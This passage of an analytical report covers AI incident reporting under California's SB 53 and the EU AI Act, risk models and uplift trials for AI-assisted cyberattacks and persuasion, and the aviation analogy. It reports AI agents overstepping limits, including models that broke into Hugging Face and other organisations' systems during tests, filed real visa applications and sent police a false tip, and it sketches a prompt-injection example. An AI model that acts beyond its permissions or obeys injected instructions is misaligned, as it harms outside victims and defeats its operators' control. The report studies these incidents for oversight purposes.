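The law also covered few companies at first. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. Other companies may have crossed the computing threshold without disclosing it, or may have crossed it since then.

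Californians won't see the individual reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary without names. A summary with no incidents could mean that no serious incidents had happened or that companies hadn't reported them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

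The EU's AI Act sets a lower bar for harm. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's voluntary code for developers adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an event must be.

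### Who reported the Hugging Face breach

The first big test of these rules came in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure earlier that week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had reported the breach to the police without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in during an internal test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

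The public therefore first heard about the breach from the victim. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources, who said OpenAI didn't know what had happened until after the attack was over. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said in its announcement that its own security team discovered the models' unusual activity. Both could be true if the team found the activity only after reading Hugging Face's post. How OpenAI found out matters because a smaller victim might never have noticed the intrusion, leaving only OpenAI able to report it.

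Hugging Face and OpenAI later published much more detail. By 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). On 29 July OpenAI (2026) updated its notice to say that it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, would assess the models' behaviour. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, which set out the key events and a plan that included stronger security for its research systems, closer monitoring and a centralised process for responding to incidents.

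METR and Redwood published their own findings on the same day. Their report let outsiders check OpenAI's account of what the models did, but it is much weaker evidence about the company, because OpenAI limited what they could investigate. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security failed, or how effectively it investigated and fixed the problem.

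### Why California got no report and the EU did

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage, so most of the law's definition clearly didn't apply.

It is less clear whether the part about deceiving a developer applied. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and the breach happened while OpenAI was testing cyber capability. A regulator could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply, though it would still have had to show that any deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local summarises the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which would leave out this breach. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make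 every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

California's attorney general opened an investigation anyway. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That wording closely matches the Hugging Face breach, so the extended law would probably have covered it.

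European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. These briefings were private, and the Commission's enforcement powers didn't begin until 2 August. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), a spokesman later confirmed that OpenAI had also filed an incident report but declined to say when. Without the date, outsiders can't check whether the company met the code's five-day deadline.

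The spokesman was answering questions about a different case, in which thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had used a German website for developers as a message board. Euractiv found that OpenAI had formally reported the Hugging Face breach but not the German case. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also been active on RubyGems, an online software library, and OpenAI filed no report about that either. The researchers claimed that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this and that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks. If the researchers were right, the EU's record is missing an attempted attack, but otherwise there may have been no serious incident to report.

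The duty to report may be weaker than this one case suggests. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *Hugging-Face-Hack* (Stegmüller) describes a dispute over whether the Act covers tests that a developer runs before putting a model on the market. If it doesn't, a developer could have a serious accident with an unreleased model and not have to report it to the AI Office. The office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), and its conclusions may show how it interprets the law.

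### The other disclosures of 2026

After the breach, developers reviewed their own records. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article, written by an executive at a security company, puts the real number at more than 80, based on his own tally, and says that about half the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. Some of the cases date from April and May, so the disclosures don't show that incidents became more common in July.

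The delays in the table come from TechRadar and the other reports on these cases, or from the dates they give.

| Event | Developer | Delay | Time from the event until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | 8 to 10 days | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |
| False homicide tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days | Anthropic noticed it |
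| Breach of Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI | 84 days | OpenAI told Australia |
| Use of a German website, from 11 May | OpenAI | 116 days | Reuters reported it |
| Activity on RubyGems, May | OpenAI | About 4 months | Outside researchers revealed it |
| Breach of three companies, May | Google | About 4 months | Google confirmed it |
| 20 incomplete US visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | About 2 to 5 months | Anthropic disclosed it publicly |
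| Breach of three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Up to 4 months | Anthropic disclosed it publicly |

Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government visa form. The copy failed to load, and the model submitted applications on the real State Department website, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

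These delays aren't directly comparable, because some end when the developer notices the event and others when the victim or the public hears about it. The distinction matters in the Philadelphia case, where Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip but told the police soon after finding it, in early October. A law requiring a report within 15 days of discovery, or even within 24 hours, would have removed very little of that delay, most of which better monitoring would have prevented.

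Late notice can also make an investigation impossible. Companies typically keep security logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. An organisation that heard from a developer after 84 days would have six days to save its oldest relevant logs, and one that heard after four months would already have lost them.

Anthropic's disclosure is one of the few that include a denominator. Stegmüller reports that Anthropic found the three breached organisations by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. If each organisation counts as one event, the rate is about 2 per 100,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 6. This rate is hard to use because the breaches happened when test machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet, and the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The number of runs with such a connection would be a more useful denominator.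 If there were only 300 of those, the rate would be 1 in 100. None of the runs were ordinary customer use, so the rate is almost no guide to the risk from the products Anthropic sells.

### The American practices of October 2026

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded in October by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process, according to Hoefer. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA also published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

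They centre on control incidents, meaning significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise an operator's limits, and on near misses. Control incidents originate with the AI system, whereas ordinary cybersecurity incidents target a computer system or its data. The Hugging Face breach fits both descriptions. Hugging Face would record an intrusion and OpenAI a loss of control, so adding the two records together would count one event twice. The visa applications count only as control incidents, because nobody's security failed.

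National Law Review explains that an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Suppose a criminal sends a dental practice an email containing hidden text that tells the agent to copy patient files, and the agent obeys. This theft, an example of prompt injection, would not be a control incident, because the criminal instructed the agent. The exclusion also applies to a model that someone has secretly trained to misbehave. It would apply to the Chinese espionage campaign too, since people chose the targets.

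This rule makes sense because an agent that obeys a criminal has a different fault from one that oversteps without being told to, and engineers would fix them differently. But someone has to establish the cause before classifying the event, and on the first day a victim can't tell whether an agent acted on its own or on hidden instructions. A developer may also prefer to blame an outsider. Records of control incidents alone would leave out deliberate misuse, which is the main concern behind most tests of cyberattack capability.

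Under the practices, developers should preserve logs that agents can't alter, and notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. Developers should first make any reports that the law requires, and can then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI at NIST and a similar centre at the National Security Agency. Including near misses goes further than California's law. But companies choose which cases to share, and Hoefer points out that a candid report could help someone who is suing the company. The practices also include no equivalent of the partial protection from penalties that pilots get when they report their mistakes to NASA.

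A TechRadar article criticises the practices for leaving out the victims. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and none of the outside organisations affected by the disclosed cases was doing either at the time. The criticism is only partly fair, because the practices do tell developers to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with them. But the document is voluntary, so it gives victims no right to any of this, and it has no advice for them on finding an intruding agent in their own systems. The writer's company sells security services to such organisations, so he has a commercial interest in making this criticism, but the 84-day wait in Australia supports his point. NIST plans further guidance, possibly including a separate part on misuse and malfunction, but MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines.

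### Persuasion

None of these systems would record an AI that changed people's political beliefs. Suppose 10,000 voters discuss a referendum proposal with a chatbot, and 47% end up supporting it, compared with 45% of similar voters who didn't. The chatbot has added about 200 supporters to the 4,500 there would have been anyway. Nobody, including the voters themselves, can tell which of the 4,700 those 200 are. An incident report needs a date, a victim and some damage, but the only evidence here is a difference between two groups.

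California's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't cover persuasion. The EU requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but they have to report an incident only if it leads to a listed harm, such as a breach of fundamental rights. To show that an influence campaign had breached voters' rights, someone would first have to establish how it affected them.

A record can document an attempt to cause harm even when its effect is unknown. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Investigators traced the calls to a political consultant, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. A recording of the call exists, but there is no reliable figure for how many people stayed at home because of it.

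Influence operations are organised campaigns that hide who is behind them, often with fake accounts. Company reports on these campaigns are the nearest equivalent to an incident record. Meta has for years published reports on the networks it removes, and OpenAI began to publish its own in May 2024. OpenAI's first report described five covert operations that had used its models, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. OpenAI rated them on a six-level scale of how far such a campaign spreads, and none scored above 2. A low score is evidence that few people saw the material, but it doesn't show whether the material changed those people's opinions. Like developers' reports on hacking, these reports are biased because they cover only the campaigns that a company caught and chose to describe.

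Independent researchers could look for the campaigns that companies miss, but they need the platforms' data. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many of them used to follow how posts spread, and its replacement is open to fewer people. Since October 2025, EU law has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Platform data can show how many people saw a post and who shared it, but not what a chatbot told a voter in private, because usually only the voter and the company that runs the chatbot have a record of that conversation.

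## Estimating real-world harm from test scores

Records of AI incidents are too patchy to show how much damage AI systems cause, and test scores don't measure damage. Some researchers therefore try to calculate the damage with a risk model. They break a harmful event into steps, estimate each step with and without AI, and combine the estimates.

Nuclear engineers call this approach probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first such study of reactor safety in 1975. Critics attacked the numbers, and in 1979 the commission rejected some of the findings. But the study had identified seemingly minor events as a major source of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year developed from such events. A risk model can therefore help people find weak points even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong.

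### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that criminal groups attack dental practices, lock the patient files and demand a ransom. All the numbers here are invented. The model is:

expected damage per year = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

To succeed, a group has to get into the network, take control of it and lock the files before anyone notices. Each step's probability assumes that the group has completed the step before, so the chance of success is the product of the three. Without AI, it is 20% × 50% × 40% = 4%. If 200 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 80 attacks succeed. If each does $100,000 of damage, the total is $8 million a year.

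A new AI model then solves a difficult set of hacking puzzles. Experts look at the score and re-estimate each input, assuming the criminals can use the model.

| Input | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, range | Yearly damage over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 300 | 200–800 | $27–108 million |
| Attempts per group | 10 | 15 | 10–30 | $27–81 million |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 25% | 20–30% | $32–49 million |
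| Chance of taking control | 50% | 60% | 50–70% | $34–47 million |
| Chance of locking the files | 40% | 50% | 40–60% | $32–49 million |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $120,000 | $100,000–200,000 | $34–68 million |

The best guesses give $40.5 million a year, about five times the damage without AI. The last column shows how the result changes when one input varies and the others stay at their best guesses. The number of groups changes the result most, but a hacking test provides almost no information about how many criminals will take up the tool. The test is most relevant to the three success probabilities, and each changes the result by only $14–16 million.

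The damage would be $8 million if every input were at the bottom of its range and about $605 million if every input were at the top. Neither is likely, so modellers run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, favouring values near the best guess, and multiplies them. It repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the result could vary.

The average result can be well above the product of the best guesses. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a distribution with this average:

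average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

In the dental example, this gives averages of 367 groups, 16.7 attempts and $130,000 per success. The ranges for the success probabilities are symmetrical, so their averages equal the best guesses. If the inputs vary independently, the average damage is about $60 million, about 50% more than the $40.5 million from the best guesses. The small chance of 800 groups accounts for much of the difference.

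### What experts have estimated

SaferAI, a research organisation, first tried the method on a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group attacking a large company was to create and deploy its malware successfully. They gave the experts a starting estimate of 25% for a group without AI. The experts then looked at five of the 40 capture-the-flag puzzles in Cybench. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI could solve.

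The estimate rose to 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. These ranges come from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two for misinterpreting what was asked.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions from the same scores. One group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve complex puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle, so the AI would add little. Agreement within a group may not mean much, because members saw one another's estimates before giving their final ones. For the easiest puzzle, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after a five-minute discussion with colleagues whose estimates were about 25%. That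 expert may have misread the question at first or followed the others. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, and that researchers need tests closer to what attackers do.

SaferAI's later project, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, models nine complete attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It takes the possible steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 categories. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Under the procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. The model uses the second set of estimates.

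The procedure is slow. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to estimate ten inputs at five levels of AI capability, with a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. The human experts covered only this scenario, and for the other eight scenarios the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts.

The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts' answers allowed for AI tools misleading skilled attackers. But their ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the model without AI, which removes rare, very costly outcomes and lowers the average even if AI doesn't change the attack. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI makes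 these attacks less dangerous.

In the small-company scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large with the humans' figures. If the humans were right, the other eight scenarios may greatly understate the risk. No record of actual damage from AI-assisted ransomware is good enough to show which group was closer.

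The human experts also disagreed with one another, much more about quantities than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some were hardly less confident when they were outliers. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, and the expert may have overlooked the starting figure.

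The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defences don't improve, and both assumptions raise the estimates. The "current" AI in these risk models could solve only 55% of Cybench. Newer AI models have completed whole attacks on simulated networks, so the other case, in which AI can solve every task in the project's two benchmarks, is probably now more realistic.

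### Should experts estimate the total directly?

One critic of these models argues that experts would do better to study an AI system in detail and estimate the yearly damage directly. If a type of attack became very profitable, many more criminals would try it. If losses grew, companies would spend more on defence, and governments might intervene. A model that multiplies fixed inputs leaves out these reactions, but an expert who estimates the total can account for them. The critic also sees little value in expert agreement on individual steps. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the modeller's formula hides that disagreement.

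The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier. When the question is broad, each expert may imagine a different attack, so their answers aren't comparable. The modellers also cite older research in which people made better estimates after breaking a question into parts. And a company couldn't tell from a single total which step of an attack to defend against first. The modellers accept that they haven't compared the two methods on cyberattacks, and they would like to use direct estimates to check the detailed models.

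The critic's argument is strongest for the total, because the number of attackers had the largest effect in the dental example and is also the input most likely to change as attacks become more profitable. The modellers have a better case for finding the weakest step, because a mistake about the number of attackers would affect every step equally. SaferAI hasn't yet checked its models against real incidents.

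### What it costs to change a vote

Persuasion needs a simpler model, because the main steps are getting people's attention and changing their minds:

people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × lasting change in support

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated these inputs using two survey experiments with 10,417 people, expert judgement and small advertising campaigns. In the first experiment, people either talked to a chatbot or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In the second, which covered three issues, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real 30-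 to 60-second campaign advertisements.

The researchers then worked out what it would cost to reach people outside a survey. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, first offering no payment and then offering $1. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
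|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the advertisement only because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect in real life and the advertisement would keep 1%. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in real life, and 1% was the lowest answer. The highest was 60% and the median was 14%. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded, and the chatbot would cost roughly 7 to 10 times as much. Even with the 1% assumption, using Google's price data would lower the advertisement's cost to $5–16 per person persuaded.

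The other inputs are uncertain too. "Persuaded" here means supporting a policy, and someone can change their mind about college fees without changing their vote. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, unlike the models Chen and colleagues tested. If the lasting effect doubled to 10 points, the chatbot's cost would halve. If the effect were only the 1.9 points that remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' ten-month follow-up, the cost would rise to about $126–194.

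Getting many people's attention through advertising is also hard. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and persuade about 57,000 people, or one in 2,300 who saw it.

This limit applies to a campaign that has to recruit its own audience. The company behind a popular chatbot already has an audience, and so would anyone who secretly gained control of the chatbot. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Each conversation in their study cost about 5 cents to run, so with free access to users and the same 5-point effect, the cost per person persuaded would be about $1. If one in ten of those daily users had one conversation like this, about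 600,000 people would change their view. Real users might react differently from paid participants, but the example shows that the cost depends far more on who controls the chatbot than on a few extra points of persuasiveness.

### Measuring uplift with people

A randomised uplift trial, which compares people who have AI with people who don't, can replace some of the experts' guesses with measurements. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives a good reason to run one. Leading models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but benchmarks don't measure whether a beginner can get the right help from a model and use it in a laboratory.

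In a trial that ran from June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from genetic material. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were nearly equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would nearly double the success rate.

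A poor result could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that people used it badly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, helps to separate these explanations by comparing novices with AI, novices without it, human experts, and the AI models working alone. If a model does better alone than with a novice, the limiting factor is how the novice uses it.

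*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a comparable early study of cyberattacks, in which 62 Meta employees attempted hacking challenges for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with the company's Llama 3 model as well. Everyone used the AI second and on different challenges, so practice or easier challenges could explain any improvement.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 157 people to work with or without AI. AISI commissioned the trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three multi-stage attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the differences were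 small enough to be due to chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it kept them going by giving them basic skills, motivation or both. In a risk model, this could mean more attackers as well as a higher chance of success. But the participants had agreed to attempt the challenges, so the trial can't show how many people would start an attack unprompted. The AI also refused at least one request from half of the participants who used it. Criminals using a model without safeguards wouldn't face these refusals, so the trial may understate how much AI could help them.

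The results were out of date almost as soon as RAND published them in May 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026) gave the same challenges to Anthropic's agent Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The person running the agent used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

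This retest changed both the models and the way people used them, so it can't show which mattered more. It also didn't test novices, some of whom might struggle to install the agent. Even so, anyone estimating the risk from amateurs in 2026 would be wrong to use the near-zero success rates from the harder challenges. Like AISI, Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, who might also benefit from AI. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

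## Whether the comparison with aviation and cybersecurity holds

People who want better records of AI incidents often cite aviation as their model. The founders of the AI Incident Database did so explicitly, according to Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*. The argument has four steps:

1. Aviation became safer partly because it measured its failures.
2. The measuring worked because accidents were visible, countable, attributable to a cause and repeated on similar machines.
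3. Harms from AI share enough of these features.
4. AI companies and governments should therefore build similar records.

The third step is the weakest, and it is much weaker for persuasion than for cyberattacks. Cybersecurity is a useful intermediate case because its harms are deliberate and often hidden, as many AI harms are, but its records are good enough for some predictions.

### How much of aviation's safety came from measurement

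Better design, crew training and certification also made flying safer, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The argument depends only on measurement having been one of the causes. John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, thinks it was an essential one.

In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer writes that accident rates imply an airliner's critical systems average more than a billion hours between failures. Each tenfold improvement in reliability requires engineers to anticipate conditions ten times rarer, and no test or model can include them all. Downer argues that manufacturers reached this reliability over decades by investigating failures and close calls for anything their tests had missed. This reading of the history is plausible, but as with the pooling of flight data, there is no comparison group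 to test it.

In Downer's account, learning from aircraft failures also depended on manufacturers keeping to one basic design, even when that meant delaying or giving up attractive new materials and technologies. This condition is hard to meet in AI, where developers compete to replace their models as fast as they can.

AI companies should spend money on counting incidents as well as on safer design, because designers need to know what to fix. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the car industry, which at first blamed drivers for accidents and responded with driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. The accident record showed that these measures weren't enough, as accidents kept rising. Attention then turned to seat belts and to how well a car protects people in a crash, and the safer designs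 saved lives.

### Which features AI harms share

| Feature | Air accidents | Cyberattacks involving AI | Political persuasion by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Almost always | Often hidden for months, sometimes for good | No, even to the person persuaded |
| Countable | Yes, under a legal definition | Only with agreed rules, since one break-in can affect hundreds of companies | Attempts can be counted, but not changed minds |
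| Attributable | Usually, from recorders and wreckage | Sometimes, from the developer's logs | Only by comparing groups of people |
| Repeated on similar machines | Yes, for decades | Models change within months, but many weaknesses recur | Models change, but their listeners don't |

A record can be useful without having every feature. Investigators can learn from a single event if they notice it and can trace its cause, even without the consistent counts needed to calculate a rate.

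The AI Incident Database was modeled on aviation's accident records, but it has no equivalent of aviation's investigators. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents, based on 4,743 reports, mostly from the media. Its editors had begun to collect official responses from companies, partly to get the technical detail that news articles lack, but only 5.8% of new incidents had such a response. Richards and colleagues accept that the database "falls short in its original mission" of helping engineers avoid one another's mistakes, though they found it useful for studying how companies and the public react to harm.

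They also describe an exception, in which official investigators published detailed reports after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. A researcher used those reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. The database's shortcomings are therefore partly due to a lack of investigation, and they don't prove that people can't learn from AI failures.

### Cyberattacks

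The closest AI equivalent to an air accident is an agent that breaks into another company's network without being told to. As in an air accident, nobody intended the harm, the developer can keep a record of what the agent did, and investigators can look for a cause to remove. But such a break-in can be less visible than an air accident. Developers or victims took months to learn of some of the cases disclosed in 2026.

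Harm is harder to attribute to AI when a criminal uses it. The victim may find the intrusion but be unable to tell whether AI helped, and the criminal might have succeeded without it. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a suspected side effect also occurs for other reasons. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study designed to include 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. The researchers expected about 16 cases of liver trouble in such a population, so they added a comparison group of similar size. Cybersecurity researchers would struggle to find a comparable group of criminals without access to AI.

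Criminals also change their methods when defenders learn to stop them, so last year's attacks may be a poor guide to next year's. Aviation's accident rate avoids much of this problem because it excludes sabotage and terrorism. But EPSS can still forecast fairly well which software flaws attackers will exploit, because it draws on a large set of recorded attempts, which AI researchers lack.

Publishing the details of an incident can also help attackers. Wei and Heim say that sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning, but warn that sharing security vulnerabilities, and perhaps details of AI misuse, carries risks. An account of why an agent strayed outside its test would mainly help other developers, but publishing the prompts a criminal used to get past a model's safeguards would also help other criminals.

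By the time investigators understand an incident, the developer may have replaced the model. UK AISI found a large improvement between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview that it tested weeks apart, so one version's failure rate may not apply to the next. Lessons about the equipment and permissions around a model will probably stay useful for longer than lessons about the model's behaviour. For example, Anthropic's models breached three organisations from test machines that should have been offline, and a newer model on the same machines could do the same.

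For cyberattacks, the comparison supports recording and investigating incidents, especially those an AI agent causes by itself. It gives less reason to expect a reliable national rate of AI-assisted attacks, since there isn't one even for cyberattacks in general.

### Persuasion

In the invented referendum example, nobody could identify which voters the chatbot had persuaded. Medical researchers have still learned about some harms that are hard to attribute in any one patient. Weidinger and colleagues cite an American database of suspected vaccine side effects, which helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. But doctors could diagnose the inflammation in each patient. A similar database for persuasion would have no clear event to record, because no examination can detect that an AI has changed someone's belief.

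The number of attempts to sway voters with chatbots, such as covert campaigns, could double without changing a single vote, so repeated experiments are better evidence of how persuasive chatbots are. The results may also apply to later models to some extent, because the listeners will still be people. For example, the amount of checkable information in a conversation predicted how persuasive both humans and AI were.

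Aviation is a poor model for measuring persuasion, and cybersecurity is little better, because the records in both fields depend on technical events that someone can detect.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose an AI agent completes *n* jobs without causing a particular harm. If each job independently has a probability *p* of causing it, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

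(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 jobs without the harm. If the harm happens once, showing this takes about 47,000 jobs.

Even this would be only modestly reassuring. The dental agent in the invented example did 2 million jobs in a year, so a rate just below 1 in 10,000 would still mean nearly 200 incidents.

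Aviation's strictest requirements are far beyond what anyone could show from failure-free flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, not counting software faults. Demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

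The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from finding none. If a developer's monitoring catches only one incident in ten, 30,000 jobs with no detected incidents show only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The formula also assumes that the jobs resemble future use, which is doubtful when attackers are looking for whatever the tests left out.

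*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses similar mathematics to work out when a clean safety test is worth citing. A run of 299 responses with no harmful ones is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. But a clean result on all 520 would barely help distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate, because it would be almost equally likely at either. One harmful response would be more informative, because it would be about twice as likely at the higher rate.

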